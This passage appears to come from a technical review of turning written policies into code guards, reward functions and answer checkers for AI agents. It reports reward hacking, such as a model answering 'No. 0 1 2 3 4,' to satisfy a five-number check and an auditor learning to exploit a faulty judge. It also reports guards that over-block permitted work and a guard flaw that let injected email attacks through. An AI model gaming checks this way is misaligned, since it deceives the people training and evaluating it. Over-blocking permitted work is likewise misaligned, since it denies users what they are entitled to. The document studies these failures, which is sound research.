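Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on the 22 airline tasks in τ-bench where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With its automatically generated guards, an agent's success rate rose from 0.450 to 0.685, and its chance of succeeding in all ten attempts rose from 0.227 to 0.500. Reminding the model of the policy before every action raised the ten-attempt figure only to 0.273.

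In all 22 tasks, though, the right outcome is to withhold something, so the test can't measure false blocks. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested ToolGuard on τ²-bench airline tasks of both kinds, 24 that call for a refusal and 26 that call for a change. GPT 5.4 generated the guards from links that people had curated. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

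| Agent | Refusals, no guard | Refusals, ToolGuard | Changes, no guard | Changes, ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.231 | 0.115 |

The guards blocked between 71% and 79% of calls that would have changed something. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they prevented failures on one refusal task but caused failures on eight tasks that called for a change. Kang and colleagues propose a rival verifier, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. Zwerdling and colleagues had tested permitted requests only on the guards themselves, not with a running agent.

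The papers disagree about whether ToolGuard's guards have access to the conversation. Without it, a guard has no good way to enforce a rule that requires a customer's confirmation. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among each guard's inputs. Kang and colleagues report in *PolicyGuard* that the guards receive no conversation history, but write in their later paper, *PolicyGuide*, that ToolGuard can use it. The published code may differ from the design, or the later paper may correct the earlier one.

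*PolicyGuard* proves this with a short piece of probability. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. A guard that sees only A estimates that probability as g(A). The lowest average squared error it can reach is

```text
E[p(H, A) · (1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from ignoring it. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call many times, half of them after the customer agreed and half without asking. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. Without it, the best estimate is 0.5 every time, so the second term is 0.25, and adding code to the guard cannot reduce it.

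The result applies to any language, because the missing information never reaches the rule. It matters a lot for the airline, where Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A guard that reads the conversation still needs a trusted record of the customer's answer, like the one Sankar and colleagues use.

### What AgentSpec's percentages mean

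*AgentSpec* is often cited for rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for a household robot. Its abstract gives them a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked tasks that were really dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous tasks that the rules blocked. With TP for dangerous tasks blocked, FP for safe tasks blocked and FN for dangerous tasks allowed:

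```text
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
```

On these definitions, the rules would miss almost three in ten risky tasks. However, the body of the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, which is recall. The counts support this, since 25 of the 250 risky tasks were used as examples in the prompt, and 215 of the 225 left for testing is 95.56%.

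Wang and colleagues calculated the 70.96% using safe versions of the tasks but don't give a formula. If the rules had also stopped 88 safe tasks, precision would be 215 / 303, or 70.96%. The abstract therefore probably has the two labels reversed. In that case, the rules missed very few dangers, but about three in ten of the tasks they blocked were safe.

A vague instruction not to pour liquids, "to prevent unsafe results", caused some of the false blocks. The model turned it into a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The researchers' own rule for the same hazard checks a list of things that may get wet, so it stops the robot from pouring water onto a laptop. With the researchers' handwritten rules, the robot completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62% without rules, and carried out no hazardous ones.

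Some of the generated rules were also too narrow. One allowed the robot to heat a kettle full of wine. In a separate test on code that an agent was about to run, rules generated by o1 stopped 87.26% of risky cases. Some of the missed cases involved sensitive files that resembled those in the examples but weren't named there.

For self-driving cars, the model received traffic laws without examples of violations, and its rules prevented five of eight violations. Its rule against collisions stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the handwritten rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Both rules prevented the collisions in the test, but the sudden stops could endanger drivers behind the car.

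### The 89 blocked runs

Mondl and Maisel checked which calls their Cedar rules would have blocked in recorded runs of an agent working with medical records. In 300 runs of the ordinary tasks with plain web requests as tools, the agent attempted to write to a record in 89, and the rules would have blocked all 89. They stress this 100% block rate more than any other result and treat it as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 requirements that Hong and colleagues implemented by hand.

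The number alone doesn't support that reading, because a single rule that forbids every write would also block 89 out of 89. Mondl and Maisel measured coverage but didn't test whether an agent could still do its job, so their result doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false ones.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, forbid any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has just confirmed. Cedar has no memory, so software outside it determines whether this has happened and passes the result to Cedar in a flag called `pending_write_confirmed`. Both rules test this flag, so if an agent never asks for confirmation, they block all its writes, including correct ones.

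The policy requires blocking unconfirmed writes, so these may well be real violations. But then most of the 100% may come from one missing confirmation question, and the figure is little help in judging the rest of the policy. The rules don't ban writes completely, since five of 84 runs with writes got through when the agent had purpose-built tools, and one of 86 did when it also had the handwritten checks.

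The runs with the handwritten checks give a rough estimate of how often the Cedar rules would block successful runs. The rules would have blocked 167 of those 300 runs, or 55.7%, and Hong and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.67 in that setting. If the two papers describe the same runs, at least 0.67 + 0.557 − 1, or about 23%, of the runs completed their task but would have been blocked under the Cedar rules. A live agent could sometimes recover from a block by asking the user, which a replay of old runs can't show.

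Mondl and Maisel's own counts show that the rules can block runs without a write, though they say this can't happen. With the purpose-built tools, the rules blocked 173 runs, and only 79 of those contained a write. The other 94 did nothing that would change a record.

One of the Cedar rules that block reading forbids queries for more than 50 records. It comes from an instruction to retrieve only what is needed. According to a comment beside the rule, the pipeline set the limit at 50 itself, and the handwritten system had no such limit. The rule fired 139 times. A doctor who needs 60 blood-pressure readings to see a trend would have to request them in two queries.

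Only part of the coverage also comes from translating the policy. For a fair comparison with the handwritten checks, Mondl and Maisel had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from the program code that Hong and colleagues had written. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, 14 came from that code. This is easy to check because Mondl and Maisel labelled every rule with the policy section or line of code it came from. They don't say how many of the policy's 88 requirements their rules cover.

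The experiment shows that a pipeline can produce a working set of Cedar rules from a long policy, with sources attached. A better test would ask doctors whether a sample of the blocked calls should have been blocked, and would also count how many tasks the agent completes with the rules in place.

### Translation as a product

Companies already offer this kind of translation to developers. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that adds ToolGuard to Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows. A developer types a policy in ordinary language, and the component generates guard code for the chosen tools. It can reuse the stored code on later runs, which is faster than regenerating it and keeps the rules the same.

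Amazon offers a similar service for Cedar, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026. It translates a plain-language rule into Cedar, runs automated checks on the translation, and reports the findings. Developers can put a rule into force despite a warning by choosing a setting that ignores the findings. Amazon later extended the service, under the name Dogwood, to rules about sequences of actions. A shop needs such a rule, for example, to require its agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund.

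### Taking a vote

A model can translate the same policy into different code each time, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge for their own pipeline. A developer can use this variation by asking for several translations and keeping the one that most of them match.

Suppose each translation is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. With five translations, the majority is right if at least three are:

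```text
10 × 0.9³ × 0.1²  =  0.0729    exactly three right
 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1   =  0.3281    exactly four right
     0.9⁵         =  0.5905    all five right
                     ------
                     0.9914
```

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to less than 1%. It works well for slips, such as a reversed comparison sign in one of the five versions.

This result assumes that the translations' errors are independent, but errors in five answers from one model to one prompt rarely are. If a model always reads 90% of policy sentences correctly and always misreads the other 10%, a majority vote of five translations, or of five hundred, is right 90% of the time, the same as a single translation. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so a shop shouldn't plan on 99.1%, which is the best that a vote of five can do at that accuracy.

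Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The four models that Rhodes tested, for instance, all tended to choose code for the credit agent's rules.

Two translations can behave identically without sharing a line of code, so a developer can run all five on the same list of refund requests and compare their decisions. Bouchekir and colleagues use a similar method for the car assistant's proposed actions, though not for its rules. Their software can sample several drafts of the actions, put the tool calls into a standard form and keep the set of calls that appears most often.

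Disagreements among the translations may be more useful than the winning translation. If three translations apply the $50 limit to each refund and two apply it to each order, the policy is probably unclear, and a manager should decide which reading is right before the shop uses either version. When the translations all agree, an unclear rule can go unnoticed. All five could leave the car's rear window open at 10%, and only the carmaker would know whether that was right.

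## Programs that score behaviour in training and evaluation

A scoring program can grade a single written answer as well as an agent's finished run. Take the instruction "answer in under 100 words and name two sources". A model might turn it into this check:

```python
def score(answer):
    short = len(answer.split()) < 100
    sources = set(re.findall(r"\([A-Z]\w+, \d{4}\)", answer))
    return 1 if short and len(sources) >= 2 else 0
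```

The function counts the words, then looks for a capitalized name and a year in brackets, such as "(Smith, 2020)", because references often look like that.

Suppose someone asks why leaves turn red in autumn. The answer "It depends (Smith, 2020) (Jones, 2021)" scores 1, although it explains nothing and both sources may be made up. A good 80-word answer that credits the US Forest Service and the Encyclopaedia Britannica scores 0, because neither name has a year in brackets.

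Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model writes several answers to the same question, the program scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares each score with the rest of its group:

```text
advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73, which makes it more likely next time, and the other three get −0.58, which makes them less likely. If the passing answer was "It depends (Smith, 2020) (Jones, 2021)", training has favoured an empty answer over three honest attempts.

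### Why a mistake costs more here than in a gate

A loophole in a gate matters when a call happens to fit it or an attacker finds it. Training finds loopholes without an attacker, because it tries many answers and reinforces whatever scores well. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, give a formula for where such training would end up in the ideal case:

```text
p_new(y)  ∝  p_old(y) · exp(R(y) / β)
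```

Here y is an answer, R(y) is its score, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose 2% of answers pass honestly before training, 1% pass through a loophole and 97% fail. With β = 0.1, a pass multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000, so after training nearly every answer passes. Honest and loophole passes keep their ratio of two to one, so about a third of all answers use the loophole. If only 0.5% had passed honestly at the start, about two thirds would use it.

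Real training falls short of this ideal but moves the model toward it. The same check used only for evaluation would have wrongly passed 1% of the original model's answers.

The damage from a faulty scoring program is also harder to undo. When a shop corrects its gate, the right rule applies to the next refund. Correcting a scoring program does not change a model that has already trained on it, so the developers have to train the model again.

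### Reward code for robots

The idea of having a language model write the scoring program comes largely from robotics. A robot that earns a point only when a cube is in the right place may never earn one by chance, so researchers write reward functions that also give partial credit, such as for moving the hand closer to the cube. Writing these functions is slow, and in a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners cited in *Eureka*, 92% designed rewards by trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

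*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions for robots. The model receives an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a description of the robot and the objects written as Python classes, and some helper functions. The software runs the model's code and returns any errors for it to correct, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. The robot then trains in a simulator. A person watches videos of the result and comments in plain words, and the model revises the code.

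On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot handled objects, the generated rewards worked about as well as rewards written by experts, or better. One failure came from an instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down, which didn't specify which way up. Checking the code for errors would not have revealed the problem, but the user saw it in the video and corrected the robot's orientation. The next reward function produced what the user had meant.

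*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the feedback on reward functions. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 reward functions. The software trains a robot with each, then scores the trained robots with the task's own fitness function. It keeps the best reward function and reports to GPT-4 how the robot's score on each part of that function changed during training, including, for example, whether the robot never improved on one part. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the search runs for five rounds. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, without the report on the parts, results on one of the two sets of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

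According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, or 24 tasks. But according to the body of the paper, Eureka matched or outperformed the experts on those 24.

One of the reward functions printed in the paper, for a robot hand turning an object, contains a term that works against its own name. Simplified, it reads:

```python
penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
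total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

The angular velocity penalty in this code is largest just above the limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, although its name suggests that it discourages fast spinning. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at 1.5. Eureka keeps whichever function trains the best-scoring robot, so an odd term like this can remain as long as the robot does well.

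Eureka also needs someone to supply the fitness function, which may not capture what people want. Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid that had to run. They trained one version with the original search and another with a person's written comments in place of the automatic report. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the second, although it ran a bit slower.

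### Where generated rewards stand

Later systems changed how the search for reward functions works. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores them as a branching tree, and *RDA* (2026) has a model look at the robot's attempts instead of relying on numbers alone. Eureka is still used as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version of it with GPT-6 Astra, in two rounds of two candidates.

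Each paper uses its own models and training budgets, so it has been hard to tell which of these changes help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilds 14 methods in one framework and compares six of them on equal budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and the other five methods were hard to tell apart. Of the 30 design choices tested, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarizing the feedback.

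The same one-sentence instruction can produce reward functions of very different quality. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the check for errors. A robot trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while a robot trained with the worst never succeeded.

A high score didn't guarantee sensible movement either. Two of the researchers rated videos of 67 trained controllers for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, though two raters are very few. The researchers then scripted a humanoid that hopped while facing backwards, and it earned a comparable reward. People had therefore written a loophole into the benchmark before any model was involved. Force measurements showed a similar problem in a simulated care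 task, where a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### AutoIF and its filters

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, applied generated checks to written answers. Their method, AutoIF, starts from handwritten instructions with one constraint each, such as a limit of 20 characters. A language model writes variations, and for each one it writes several checking functions and several test cases. Most of the work lies in discarding the bad ones:

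1. The software drops any function that Python can't compile.
2. It keeps a function only if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case only if more than half of the functions agree with it. An instruction with no surviving function or test case goes too.
3. The model reads each function and writes down the instruction it seems to check. A second model compares this with the original and drops the instruction if the two contradict each other.
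4. The software attaches the instruction to real users' questions, has the model answer them, and keeps the answers that pass more than half of the functions.
5. The model rates how well instruction, question and answer fit together from 1 to 10, and the software drops anything below 8. This removes requests such as a news article in two words.

The third filter can pass a function that checks only part of an instruction. If the instruction were "answer in under 100 words and name two sources", a function that checked only length would translate back to "answer in under 100 words". That doesn't contradict the instruction, so the function would pass. A test case with a short answer and no sources could expose it, but only if most of the other functions checked for sources. Starting from single constraints makes this mistake less likely. The second filter, like any vote among copies of one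 model, misses any misreading the copies share.

Dong and colleagues train a model on answers that pass the checks. They also pair these with answers that failed every check, so that the model learns to prefer those that pass. On IFEval, a benchmark of 25 types of checkable instruction, this raised a small Qwen2 model from 43.6% to 46.6%. Without the quality filters, it reached only 44.4%, so they accounted for most of the gain. The choice of model to write the checks and data mattered more. When GPT-4 wrote them instead of a larger Qwen2 model, the small model reached 59.5%.

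Two papers showed the limits of scoring behaviour with code. *VerIF* (2025) found that checking worked best when code handled keywords and lengths and a model handled softer requirements such as style. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of checkable constraints and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. It introduced a benchmark, IFBench, to measure this.

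### Models that learn to satisfy the checker

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports answers on IFBench that resemble "It depends (Smith, 2020) (Jones, 2021)". One prompt required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Three model judges gave that reply 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the question. Without the constraint, the same model wrote a proper explanation that scored 9.33.

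Among current frontier models, those that passed more checks tended to give worse answers. That is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't train those models. They therefore trained five setups of small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the checkers' scores:

| Training | Checks passed (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers' scores alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
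| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five setups, but a developer who looked only at the middle column would choose the second row. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the quality scores, so any weaknesses it has as a judge affect them. However, the drop is large, and the empty replies are easy to recognize without a judge.

CALIF is Yoon and colleagues' remedy, and it needs no judge during training. Before training starts, the original model answers each question twice, once with the constraint and once without. The software then calculates how probable the original model would find each answer if it had seen only the question. These two values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, become the limits for a new answer with value ℓ:

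```text
ℓ < ℓ₀          checker's score
ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁     checker's score, plus 0.1 if it is above zero
ℓ > ℓ₁          0
```

A bare list of five numbers is an improbable reply to a question, so it would probably miss the bonus. The upper limit is there because a simpler first version, meant to close one loophole, rewarded probable answers without limit and taught models to repeat predictable phrases.

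CALIF raised the pass rate by 7.66 points, less than half of the 17.95 points gained by training on the checkers alone, but the smaller gain seems to be more useful. On three other benchmarks, which grade answers against written criteria, models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the checkers alone did so in 14.

### Training an auditor to find broken rules

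In PROBE, Mishra and colleagues used scores to train an auditor, a small model that plays a customer and tries to get a flight-booking assistant to break its rules. The assistant never changes. It works in a simulated service with eight tools and 20 policies, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and never booking flights to restricted destinations.

Ordinary code checks 16 of the policies against the conversation, the tool calls and the database. During training, a hybrid check that included a model judge handled the other four, which cover mentioning upgrades, suggesting a return flight, getting explicit confirmation before a change, and keeping internal pricing secret.

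The reward had to discourage repetition. An early version gave credit for every violation, and it produced auditors that wrote messages of more than 130 words, dropped the customer role and got stuck in loops. In the final version, an auditor gets full credit for the first violation of a policy in a conversation, half for the second and none after that. It also earns credit for reaching new parts of the booking process, finding rarely broken policies and sounding like a real customer.

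The best auditors found violations of 12 of the 20 policies, according to the scores used in training. A larger untrained model found violations of seven. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases from the four judged policies by hand and disagreed with each other on one case. The judge agreed with them on only 39.6% of the rest. It had flagged 77% of the cases as violations, while the researchers had flagged 20%. Every violation it reported of the confirmation rule, one of the most serious rules, was false.

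One auditor had learned to exploit the judge's errors. During its GRPO training, the number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a code check confirmed none of them. The assistant had hardly any chance to break the confirmation rule. In the auditor's final test, the assistant made 461 searches but only six holds and three bookings. Auditors trained with DPO showed no such rise. DPO uses only the best and worst message in each group and ignores how far apart their scores are.

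Mishra and colleagues then rescored the same auditors with code for all 20 policies. The best result fell from 60% to 55%, the untrained model stayed at 35%, and the ranking didn't change. Rescoring corrects the measurement, but the auditors had already trained on the judge's mistakes. The new code relies partly on text patterns, which can miss a violation in unusual wording, and the human study tested only the judge, not the code. A set of fixed scripts also reached 55%, but only when their writer knew in advance what would trigger each policy.

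### Generated code or a model as the judge

Code is more consistent than a model judge. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in simulated environments, measured how often model judges give different verdicts on the same run. Three models each judged 100 runs five times, with a report of what had changed in the database. The reward flipped at a rate of 9.2% to 23.7%, depending on the model. But even a consistent judge can be inaccurate, as in PROBE, where the judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time when asked again and most of its labels were wrong.

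Model judges can grade more than code can, including tone and explanations. Code can also fail good runs when the environment has a fault the code wasn't written to handle. *Agent World Model* ranks using a model judge alone as the weakest way to train its agents, but in its results, agents trained that way beat those trained with code alone in eight of 12 comparisons, covering four measures and three model sizes. The paper reports the best results from combining the two.

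However, a model can only judge what it is shown. In the robot study, people's ratings of whether a task was complete had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark when the robot arm pushed buttons or opened drawers, but only 0.26 for humanoids. Speed and contact force are hard to see on video, but a few lines of code can read both from the simulator.

A model can learn to exploit either kind of score during training, as the five numbers and the false confirmation violations show. Errors in code are easier to fix once someone notices them, because a developer can reproduce the faulty pass, add it to the tests and correct the line that caused it. A developer can also improve a judge's prompt, but can't be sure which other verdicts will change. Judges are better at catching empty answers. A model that read "No. 0 1 2 3 4," next to the question would have caught what the code missed.

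*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends checking every exact requirement in code and counting the judge's score only for runs that pass. For the refund assistant, code would give zero to any run with an unapproved refund above $50, and a model would grade the courtesy of the remaining runs, so a polite apology could not make up for breaking the rule. But the judge also could not correct the code's mistakes. If the approval check misses a genuine approval, the run still scores zero, and the assistant learns to avoid refunds it should have paid.

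The same paper advises developers to track each kind of violation separately instead of watching only the total reward. In PROBE, the total looked like progress, and the researchers noticed the false confirmation violations only when they counted them separately and compared the count with a check that the auditor hadn't trained on.

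## Testing the translation before it is used

A translated policy can easily contain a mistake even if the model gets almost every rule right. Suppose a policy has 45 rules and the model translates each one correctly with a probability of 98%. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole set is correct is only about 40%:

```text
0.98^45 = 0.403
```

On average, 0.9 of the 45 rules will be wrong. To have a 95% chance of making no errors, the model would have to get each rule right about 99.9% of the time.

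Real errors aren't fully independent. If a model mistranslates "delivered", it will probably get every rule about deliveries wrong. When errors cluster, the chance of a perfect set is above 40%, but a set with one error tends to have several.

If checks find four in five of the wrong rules and someone corrects them, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per rule, and the chance that the whole set is correct rises to 83%. But every kind of check misses some kinds of mistake, so a shop needs more than one, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

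### Checks on the rule itself

A schema check takes very little compute and compares the names in a rule with those in the tool schema. It catches a rule written for `issue_refunds` when the tool is called `issue_refund`. Software can also reject output in the wrong format. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), 32 of 714 outputs (4.5%) didn't compile when the model wrote them without a grammar restricting their format.

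The same paper shows that loading without an error is weak evidence that rules are correct. An access-control engine from NIST, the US standards agency, accepted every compiled statement and gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But the researchers had derived the expected answers from the compiled rules, not from the original text, so the test checked only the engine. One way of exporting the rules gave more access than the policy states for 98 of 715 permissions. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes more generally that a condition can have the right types and still express the wrong relation, since `days > 30` and `days < 30` both pass a schema check.

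The next check looks for rules that always fire or never fire, as Cedar's analyser does. A rule that never fires causes no errors, so nobody would notice it without this check. A refund rule with the wrong limit still passes, because it blocks some refunds and allows others.

### Rules that can't work

A rule can use only real tool names and still be useless. Yu and colleagues counted such faults in the output of NOMOS, their compiler, in a paper from October 2026. NOMOS turns a policy into a gate in four passes:

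1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and no other pass uses a model.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposal and repairs or rejects it, then keeps the rules that a majority of the five samples contain.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

The model chooses a predicate from a fixed list, such as `user_confirmed` or `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and names the tools it applies to, without writing any code. People have already written the code for all 34 predicates, which cover the airline, retail and telecom settings of τ²-bench. They also fill in two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy each predicate and the other listing the arguments each predicate reads. People must do this work once for each new kind of business, but afterwards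 the software can check a rule by comparing lists of names.

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule therefore also blocked the two lookup tools, one for email and one for name and zip code. The agent has no other way to identify anyone, so no conversation could have got past the first step. NOMOS looks up which tools satisfy the condition and exempts them from the rule.

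It found five kinds of structural fault:

| Fault | Airline | Retail | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| The rule requires confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change a record |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Removes that tool from the rule |
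| No tool in the business can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The second fault would have required an airline customer to say "yes" before the agent could look up a flight's status. Most of the argument faults on the airline side came from applying a condition about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, which has no insurance argument. One of the rules that no tool could satisfy required a login in a setting with no login tool. None of the proposals failed because the model had invented a tool.

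The compiler reduced 79 airline proposals to 10 rules and 53 retail proposals to 5, mostly by removing duplicates rather than faulty proposals. The model answers five times, which produced 42 duplicates among the airline proposals and 45 among the retail ones. NOMOS rejected 24 airline proposals and 2 retail ones for structural faults, and dropped another 3 airline proposals and 1 retail proposal because too few samples contained them. Repeated sampling also affects the fault counts, since the four retail rules that blocked their own identification tools are probably one misreading that appeared in four of the five samples.

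Yu and colleagues then took a fixed pool of proposals and turned the checks off. Every resulting rule could work when all the checks were on, but without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One of the retail rules would have stopped every conversation.

These checks are still needed with a stronger model. When an unnamed frontier model compiled the airline policy, 6 of its 91 proposals read an argument that the tool didn't have. One of its finished rules required a login before any of the airline's 14 tools could run. NOMOS dropped that rule when it loaded the file.

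A rule that checks an argument the tool doesn't have can also be too weak. In two of AgentDojo's environments, the email tool has an argument named `recipients`, but the compiled rule looked for `recipient`, so it checked nothing and let every email through. In the Slack environment, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all by getting past rules with this fault. Making the rules check the arguments that the tools do have cut successful attacks to zero. It also lowered the share of ordinary Slack tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rules block messages to any channel that the user hasn't named. For instance, a request to post in the channel with the most members would fail because the agent has to look up which channel that is.

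NOMOS checks for these faults one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other. Suppose one rule blocks `look_up_order` until the agent has run `verify_customer`, and another blocks `verify_customer` until the agent has run `look_up_order`. Each rule passes the check, but the agent can never use either tool. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file of this kind, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning.

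### Reading the rule back

Unlike these checks, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) compares the rule with the meaning of the policy. One model translates the formal rule back into plain English, much as AutoIF does with its checking functions, and another judges whether the translation guarantees the same thing as the original requirement.

Suppose the shop's model has joined its two rules with "or" instead of "and":

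```text
allow if days_since_delivery <= 30 or manager_approved
```

A model translates this code back into English as "Allow a refund within 30 days of delivery, or at any time if a manager has approved it," which is easier to compare with the policy than the code is. The model never sees the requirement, so it can't be influenced by what the rule was supposed to say.

On a test set of 3,234 requirements paired with formal versions, this method scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher in macro recall than a single model call given both texts, depending on the formal language. Macro recall is the share of cases labelled correctly, calculated for each label and then averaged. Some of the gain came from a list of rewordings that don't change the meaning. When the single call was also given that list, the advantage fell to between 4.2 and 6.0 points. The method takes little enough compute to use on every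 rule, but both steps still depend on models.

### Tests at 30 days and $50

A test runs the rule on a case with a known answer. Many mistakes change the result only near a limit, so the most useful cases lie directly on either side of it. The shop has decided that day 30 still counts and that a refund of exactly $50 needs no approval. It can then test its rule with four cases:

| Version of the rule | 30 days, $50 | 31 days, $50 | 30 days, $50.01 | 30 days, $50.01, approved |
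|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | allow | block | block | allow |
| Blocks if `days >= 30` | block (wrong) | block | block | block (wrong) |
| Blocks if `days < 30` | allow | allow (wrong) | block | allow |
| Needs approval if `amount >= 50` | block (wrong) | block | block | allow |
| Needs approval if `int(amount) > 50` | allow | block | allow (wrong) | allow |
| Ignores the approval | allow | block | block | block (wrong) |
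| Approval also lifts the 30-day limit | allow | block | block | allow |

`int` drops the cents, so that version treats $50.01 as $50. A test at $51 would miss the error. A more typical refund, such as $20 for an order delivered ten days ago, would expose only the reversed comparison in `days < 30`.

The last version passes all four tests, so the shop needs a fifth case, an approved refund on day 31, to expose the error. Writing down the expected answer may start a useful argument, because a manager might well think her approval should lift the limit, although the policy as written doesn't allow that.

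These tests also can't detect an agent that splits $90 into two refunds of $45, because each test makes a single call. A rule that counts from the order date instead of the delivery date would also pass if the two dates were the same in the test data.

A person should write the expected answers, because a model that writes both the tests and the code can misread the policy in the same way in both. ToolGuard's tests, for example, come from a model. Running the rule still has an advantage over asking a model whether it looks right. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites Verus-SpecGym, a benchmark of formal specifications, in which running the specifications exposed errors that a model acting as judge had missed.

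### Replaying old conversations

A team that already runs an agent has records of real requests, including kinds that nobody thought to test. It can run a new gate over those records and count what the gate would have refused. NOMOS does this without calling a model. For each pair of rule and tool, it looks at conversations that ended well, calculates the share of calls to the tool that the rule would have refused, and flags the pair if that share is at least 90%.

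Yu and colleagues caught the inverted telecom rule this way. It had passed every structural check but blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests, and those requests appeared in about half of the 96 successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The right correction was therefore to remove the condition from payment requests and keep it for the line-resuming tool.

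The 90% threshold is less convincing. Yu and colleagues say they set it below 100% because this faulty rule had refused 47 of 49 calls. They fitted the threshold to the one faulty rule they knew about, and the replay has flagged no other. In the airline setting, the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful conversations (83.3%), so it passed. Passing it was probably right, since most such refusals concerned a second change made on a single "yes", and a live agent could ask again.

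The replay missed a rule that was wrong less often. The airline policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both because they use the same tool, and it wrongly refused at least four cabin changes in the successful conversations. Someone would have had to read the individual refusals to find this error.

Replay has other limits. It never flags a rule that allows too much, and a new shop has no records to replay. A refusal in a successful conversation isn't always a mistake, since the benchmark can pass a run that broke the policy. A recorded agent also can't react to being refused.

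### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues also ran the gate live on τ²-bench, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so that the gate wouldn't be grading itself:

| Setting | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
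| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

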